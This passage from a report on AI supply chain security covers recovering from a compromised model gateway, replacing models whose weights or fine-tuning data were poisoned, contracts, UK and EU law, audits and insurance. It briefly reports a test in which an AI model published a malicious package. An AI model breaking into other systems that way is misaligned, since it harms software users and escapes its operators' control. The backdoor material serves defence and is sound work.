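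However, a policy of using many allied suppliers often means relying on several American companies, which one American law could restrict at once. Suppliers in different allied countries may also buy the same chips or rent the same data centres. A government that follows this policy has to check which dependencies its suppliers share, and accept that some allies may serve their own hospitals first in a crisis.

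The two policies conflict less if a country separates running models from training them. Running an adequate open-weight model for hospitals, power companies and water companies takes far less than the huge investment needed to train a leading model, and would cover the emergencies that most justify domestic capacity. A modest reserve of domestic computing, with copies of essential data in at least one allied country, seems a better use of money than competing with the largest laboratories. This wouldn't satisfy people who want domestic AI for economic or military reasons rather than for emergencies.

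### Recovering from a compromise

In an outage, staff want to restore the old service quickly. After a compromise, that can put the attacker back in. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to have an incident response plan for the AI supply chain and to set up clear channels for reporting concerns. Suppose the retailer learns at 9 am that the gateway version it installed yesterday is malicious:

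1. **Find the exposure.** Staff search the inventory, lock files and installation logs for that version, including on test machines and developers' laptops. They copy the logs before anyone deletes anything.
2. **Isolate the affected machines.** Staff disconnect them from the network but leave them switched on, because evidence in a computer's memory disappears when the power goes off. The simple program takes over from the assistant. The person on duty should be able to order this without waiting for a manager.
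3. **Revoke the credentials.** From a clean computer, staff replace every key that the gateway could read, starting with any that can create other keys. If they did this before isolating the machines, the malware could steal the new keys too. They then try each old key to make sure it fails.
4. **Restore known-good versions.** Staff build a new gateway from the last lock file that predates the intrusion, and don't try to clean the old machine. The relevant date is when the attacker got in, which may be long before anyone noticed.
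5. **Retest the model's behaviour.** The attacker could have changed the assistant's instructions, the documents it reads or the rules for choosing a model. The nightly tests should pass before it regains access to orders.
6. **Notify those affected.** The retailer tells its customers, its suppliers and the authorities what happened and what they need to do.

The first four steps must finish in order on each machine, but the sixth should begin during the first because other victims may still be running the malicious version, and legal deadlines can start when the retailer becomes aware of a breach.

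Cloudflare was a Drift customer, and its response is a good model for the third step. It searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

If someone tampered with the water company's model, staff must also review the decisions that operators made with its help. The pumping records from those decisions may be unsuitable for training the next version.

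### When to replace a model

The safer response to a compromised model is to go back to a version from before the attack, if there is one. The model has no malicious line of code that a patch could delete, and retraining may leave some backdoors in place.

| What the attacker changed | Last version to trust | What the water company must do | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights in use | The approved copy in the registry | Reload it and check its hash | Under an hour |
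| The fine-tuning data | The publisher's original weights | Clean the data, fine-tune again and repeat the acceptance tests and trial | Six weeks |
| The original open-weight model | None from that publisher's version | Choose another model, then do all the same work | Three months |

Planning by hand costs the water company about £240 a day, or £10,000 over six weeks, which is a small price for not running a suspect model. The company should keep the original weights and every version of the training data, because without them a six-week repair could take three months.

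The retailer can't inspect or repair its hosted model. If the host discovers a compromise, the retailer can only switch to its second supplier and wait. Before switching back, it should ask the host which version replaced the compromised one and how the host knows the new version wasn't derived from it.

### Rehearsals and measurements

A written plan can depend on the service that has failed. The retailer might store its emergency phone numbers in the same cloud region as its gateway, or need a working cloud login to change its settings. The AWS outage blocked both logins and support requests. Staff should therefore complete at least one rehearsal without using the main cloud provider.

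The retailer can start with a two-hour discussion in which a facilitator reads out events and staff explain what they would do. This costs little and quickly reveals any confusion about who is in charge. The retailer should then practise on real systems, because people often describe steps that no longer work. Each of the four kinds of event needs its own rehearsal, because staff who have practised only for outages may restart a compromised gateway as soon as they can.

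The retailer can track a few measurements. The targets are illustrative.

| Measurement | Target | How often to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find every system that uses a named package | 1 hour | Twice a year |
| Time to move all questions to the second model | 5 minutes | Monthly, while the shop is busy |
| Share of regression tests that the second model passes | 95% | Weekly |
| Time to replace every key in the gateway and see the old ones fail | 4 hours | Twice a year |
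| Time to build a new gateway from the lock file | 8 hours | Yearly |
| Age of the newest backup with another provider | 24 hours | Daily, with a trial restoration every quarter |

A few successful rehearsals don't establish that a backup is reliable. If the switch to the second model works in all 12 monthly tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, since 0.78¹² ≈ 5%). With 52 successful weekly tests, the limit falls to about 6%. Automatic switches are easy enough to test weekly, but nobody can rebuild a gateway that often, so the retailer should allow more time for a rebuild than its one rehearsal took.

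Staff also improvise during real incidents. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security published questions for companies to ask themselves, including who approved emergency network changes, whether people moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone created accounts "just for now". The retailer should ask these questions after every rehearsal and remove whatever staff added, because an attacker could later use a forgotten emergency account to get in.

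The retailer should run some rehearsals unannounced, and one without the engineer who knows the gateway best. If nobody else can finish the recovery, the retailer should add that engineer to its inventory of dependencies.

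## Dividing responsibility through contracts, standards and law

An organisation recovering from a supplier's failure needs that supplier to answer questions, preserve logs and fix its own faults. Many suppliers have never promised to do any of this, yet the organisation's customers will still expect the organisation to fix everything.

### How responsibility gets lost

A deployer usually answers to its customers for the whole system, including the parts it can't inspect. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

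*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why a deployer in this position struggles to pass responsibility back up the chain. Several organisations contribute to each result, so no single one controls it. Each also has an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which it can't see who else is involved. Large providers write the service terms and can push liability onto their customers. Many chains also cross borders, which lets providers choose convenient laws. The retailer can't see past its model's host, so it doesn't know which firms labelled the training data.

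Some obstacles to assigning responsibility predate today's AI supply chains. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisit four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is "ownership without liability", in which software companies claim the rights of an owner but disclaim the duties. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023) and found that working on one module encouraged them to see responsibility as somebody else's.

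*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons, may not know about it, or may make a sound component that becomes risky only when combined with others. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This works well when a host changes a model without announcing it, because the host meets all four criteria. It works less well for a flaw in a free package, because the volunteers who wrote it control the code, while the companies that profit from it have the money to check it.

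Nobody knows how often responsibility is left with no organisation. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to document the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains.

Contracts often limit what a supplier must pay when something goes wrong, typically to the last 12 months' fees. If a retailer pays its hosting provider £24,000 a year and a leak at the provider costs the retailer £400,000 (both figures are illustrative), such a limit lets it recover at most 6% of its loss. Open-source licences usually exclude liability altogether. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but this may not help if the contract is under foreign law, as contracts with AI companies often are.

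### Who answers for what at the retailer

The retailer can find its gaps by comparing who controls each matter with what its current terms provide. These terms are illustrative.

| Matter | Who controls it | What the current terms provide | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The host receives customers' questions; the retailer's gateway logs them | The host won't train on them | No promise to name other firms that see them |
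| Model changes | The host | The host may "improve the service at any time" | No notice, and no right to the old version |
| Vulnerability notices | The host, the cloud provider and the gateway's developers, each for its own software | Notices on three public websites | Nobody at the retailer has the job of reading them |
| Incident reports | Whichever company the attacker entered | The host reports leaks of personal data "without undue delay" | The host can keep quiet about tampering that leaks nothing |
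| Audit | The host and the cloud provider | A yearly security certificate | It covers servers and staff, but not the model's behaviour |
| Exit | The host holds settings and logs | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice | Too little time to test a replacement |

The retailer can close the gap in vulnerability notices today by making a named employee responsible for them. It can negotiate with the gateway's developers only if it buys support from them, because a free licence gives it no supplier to hold accountable.

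### Terms that would fill the gaps

The draft terms below are in plain language, and a lawyer would need to turn them into a contract. The last column is a judgement about a small buyer dealing with a large AI company.

| Matter | Draft term | What a small buyer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "You will use our customers' questions only to answer them, delete them after 30 days, and tell us before any other company receives them." | Most of it. British data protection law already requires similar terms when a supplier handles personal data for a customer |
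| Model changes | "You will give us 90 days' notice before changing or withdrawing the version we use, unless there is an urgent safety reason." | Rarely by negotiation, but some hosts sell dated versions and publish retirement dates |
| Vulnerability notices | "If a serious flaw affects us, you will tell our security contact within 24 hours what to do." | Public notices; a personal warning only with an expensive plan |
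| Incident reports | "You will tell us within 24 hours if anyone tampers with the model or reaches our keys, and keep the logs for a year." | Prompt notice of leaked personal data, but probably not the rest |
| Audit | "Each year you will give us an independent report on the service's security and answer our questions about it." | The report, but no right to send an auditor |
| Exit | "We can export our settings and logs, and you will keep the service running for 90 days after either of us ends the contract." | The export. No term helps if a government orders the supplier to stop |
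| Liability | "If you break these promises, you will pay our losses up to £1 million." | No, except perhaps from a smaller supplier |

The retailer should therefore spend little time arguing with a large host and more time choosing between hosts. A host that already sells dated versions gives better protection than one that promises to consider offering them.

The water company can probably get all seven terms from its contractor, because it is an important customer. It should also require the contractor to monitor security notices for all 143 packages, which the present contract assigns to nobody, and to impose the same terms on any subcontractor. The company should ask for proof of insurance too, because a promise to pay £1 million is worth little from a firm with £50,000 in the bank.

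Very large buyers can improve terms for others. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that NHS England has followed its supply chain security charter with an open letter to suppliers across health and care. Small retailers could do something similar through a trade association that negotiates one set of terms for all its members.

### What the codes and laws require

A contract binds only the organisations that sign it, so the retailer's contract with its host gives it no claim on the host's labelling firm. Standards and laws can cover firms with which the retailer has no contract.

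| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires concerning suppliers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, and ETSI's standard EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Secure supply chain processes; reasons for using poorly documented models; fresh tests before use | Code published January 2025, standard December 2025 |
| UK network security regulations and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and some digital providers; the Bill adds data centres, managed service providers and designated critical suppliers | Incident reports, and warnings to affected customers under the Bill | Regulations in force since 2018; Bill not yet law |
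| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Management of risks from direct suppliers; first incident warning within 24 hours | National laws were due in October 2024, and many countries were late |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Checks on other firms' components, an SBOM, and security fixes | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
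| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI in the EU | Protection of high-risk systems from tampering; written agreements with component suppliers | High-risk duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Financial rules: the EU's DORA and the UK critical third parties regime | Financial firms under DORA; designated technology suppliers under both | Audit and exit rights under DORA; supervision of designated suppliers under both | Both in force since January 2025 |
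| US federal procurement rules | Companies that sell to federal agencies | Whatever security evidence each agency requests | Standard security attestation withdrawn in January 2026 |

ETSI, a European standards body, published an earlier version of its AI standard with 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions covering five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* became a full European standard in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the British code and earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. Supply chain security is one of the standard's principles. The retailer could save itself much drafting by asking suppliers to follow the standard, but it would still need evidence that they do.

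The British Bill will probably matter more to the two organisations. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated organisations would have to send a basic notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72. They would also have to report some serious breaches that hadn't yet disrupted a service. The water company is large enough to fall under the existing regulations. The retailer isn't covered by them, but its cloud provider would have to warn it about any incident likely to have harmed it.

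That warning could arrive too late, because providers would have to identify affected customers after submitting the full report, which may be three days after they discovered the incident. In October's LiteLLM case, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. The retailer would therefore still want the 24-hour term in its contract after the Bill becomes law.

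The government has kept changing the Bill. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) describes a broader test for reportable incidents, and *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment on investigating AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes this as broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Such a power could reach suppliers that the retailer cannot see, if foreign companies cooperated.

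Secondary legislation will set out the details of the UK cyber bill. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the duties will start in stages, and the compliance website ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) expects little practical effect before about 2028.

European law can help British buyers because many suppliers sell the same product in both markets. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Cyber Resilience Act* that manufacturers now have to report vulnerabilities and security incidents faster and more thoroughly. From December 2027, manufacturers will generally have to support a product for at least five years. The water company could benefit when it buys its next sensor gateway. The retailer's hosted model probably falls outside the Act, which mainly covers products and the online services they need to work.

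The AI Act is further from taking full effect. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed its high-risk duties. Data Protection Report (2026), another law firm's blog, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Critical infrastructure is one of the standalone categories, but it includes only AI that serves as a safety component, so a pump scheduler that only gives advice might not be covered. The Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the provider the necessary information and technical access under a written agreement. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

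Financial firms have the strongest contractual rights. Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, a bank's contract for an important service must cover the location and return of data, help during incidents, audits and exit. The retailer's table covers nearly the same matters, but a small bank can demand terms that a much larger retailer can't, because the law requires them. In November 2025, European regulators also designated 19 critical technology suppliers for direct supervision, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

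Procurement rules bind only companies that want the government's business, though these can include most large suppliers. The government can also use the rules to exclude a supplier entirely, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A June 2026 order encourages but does not require developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

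### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December, the companies agreed to dates for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

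These commitments barely address supply chain security. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four layers of control for the capabilities and alignment of the companies' own models. The companies must also ensure that their models don't break into other systems, which would help prevent a repeat of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. None of the layers mentions chips, data contractors, software packages or hosting, even though Nvidia is a signatory. A company could include its suppliers in the standards due in January, but nothing obliges it to. The layers also don't give customers a right to read the auditor's report.

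Hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee an honest report if the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the plants polluted less. Auditors' independence is probably more important when checking an AI company's controls, because that involves more judgement than measuring pollution.

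### Why suppliers may spend too little

Supporters of compulsory rules argue that suppliers don't bear most of the harm they cause. Suppose a gateway company could spend £200,000 a year to cut its yearly chance of a serious compromise from 5% to 1%. A compromise would cost the company £1 million and its users £50 million. The company would save an average of £40,000 a year (4% × £1 million), so it has no financial reason to spend the money. Its users would save £2 million a year, but there are thousands of them and most can't tell a secure gateway from an insecure one.

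If the company had to pay a tenth of its users' losses, its own saving would rise to 4% × £6 million, or £240,000, and it would make the investment. But if it had only £2 million to lose, the threat would be worth at most £80,000 a year. Liability alone therefore works badly on small companies with many users. (All these figures are illustrative.)

Attacks also harm people outside the contract. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Many of the losses fell on the carmaker's suppliers, which had no say in its security. In the October 2026 budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches, although Martin notes that this was one bullet point in a 166-page document. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science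 and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified gaps in independent verification, incident reporting, and liability and redress for AI.

The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a business's own losses, so it would not help the retailer recover its £400,000.

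Opponents reply that rules cost money, produce paperwork and favour large companies. A requirement that costs £100,000 a year takes 10% of revenue at a company with sales of £1 million, but 0.001% at one with sales of £10 billion. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security managers dealing with overlapping British and European regimes. *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts Today* (Marrs, 2026) asks whether businesses can report an attack within 24 hours. The British proposal partly meets this objection by requiring only basic facts on the first day.

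### What earlier rules achieved

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary security code for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a standard, as it later did with the AI code. One of the code's main requirements was a public way to report vulnerabilities. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about 10% of manufacturers worldwide had one in 2018 and about 27% in 2022. The government made this and two other requirements compulsory in April 2024. If the AI code follows the same path, most suppliers will still not be following all of it in 2029.

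A newer voluntary scheme, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, has also started slowly. The government claimed more than 60 signatories by July, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone, while Britain has about 8,000 businesses with at least 250 employees (Muncaster, 2026, *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*).

Compulsory disclosure has better evidence behind it than most security rules. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states that adopted such laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. This effect is small, but notification letters are inexpensive to send.

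Evidence from infrastructure is weaker. A British government review in 2022 found that just over half of operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies since the 2018 regulations began. That figure relies on the operators' own reports, and some would have improved anyway. America's electricity grid has had a compulsory supply chain standard since October 2020, but it doesn't require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, so it may take many years to affect old equipment.

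Passing an audit can also provide little assurance of security. The American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. Two months later, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter its network and stole details of about 40 million cards.

There is some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market among fewer suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside technology vendors that websites used before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. If AI buyers reacted the same way, a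 rule meant to reduce supply chain risk could leave more of them dependent on the same few suppliers.

Detailed rules can also stay in force after the advice behind them has changed. In 2017, the US standards agency NIST told organisations to stop forcing people to change passwords regularly, because people tend to choose weaker passwords when they have to keep changing them. For years afterwards, the payment card standard still required changes every 90 days.

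In 2022, the White House began requiring software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices before selling to US federal agencies. In January 2026, its budget office withdrew the requirement as "unproven and burdensome" and let each agency decide what to ask for. "Unproven" is fair, since nobody had published a good measurement of the requirement's effect on break-ins, but nobody had shown that it failed either. Suppliers may now have to complete a different form for each agency.

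### What insurers can do

Insurance could improve security without a regulator if insurers charged careless companies more. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic security controls, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Companies that choose to get a certificate are probably more careful than others, so the controls probably account for only part of that difference. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

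Shared suppliers are a particular problem for insurers. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £100,000 claim, expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than £13 million. But if half of the customers use the same gateway, one attack on it could cost the insurer £500 million. Insurers therefore limit or exclude cover for such events, so the retailer's policy may not cover the failure it most needs to insure against.

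Insurance may not cover a cyberattack by a state. In 2017, attackers put the NotPetya malware into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. The drug company Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because they regarded the attack as an act of war, and Merck won in two courts before settling in 2024. From 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain attacks by states. The water company should ask its broker what the policy pays if a state attacks its contractor or cloud region, and whether the company would have to prove who was responsible.

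Insurance also rarely covers the whole loss. After an attack in 2025, Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit, and it recovered £100 million from its insurers.

### Which duties to make compulsory

The evidence supports a few duties that outsiders can check and that won't quickly become outdated. Suppliers should have to report serious incidents, warn affected customers at the same time as the regulator, say how long they will support a product, and let customers leave with their data. Technical details, such as how to scan a model for backdoors, belong in standards that experts can revise. The heaviest duties should fall on the few suppliers whose failure would affect many essential services, and volunteers who give software away should be exempt.

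One amendment to the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* proposed assessing risks that arise outside the law's scope but affect organisations it covers. This would be worth doing whatever else the Bill contains, because the law could cover the power company but not the developers of the gateway software it uses.

Supporters of broader rules would object that this short list relies too much on suppliers' goodwill. Their objection is strong for systems that can affect physical equipment, where compensation can't undo the harm. For the retailer's assistant, disclosure and some liability for commercial suppliers are probably enough.
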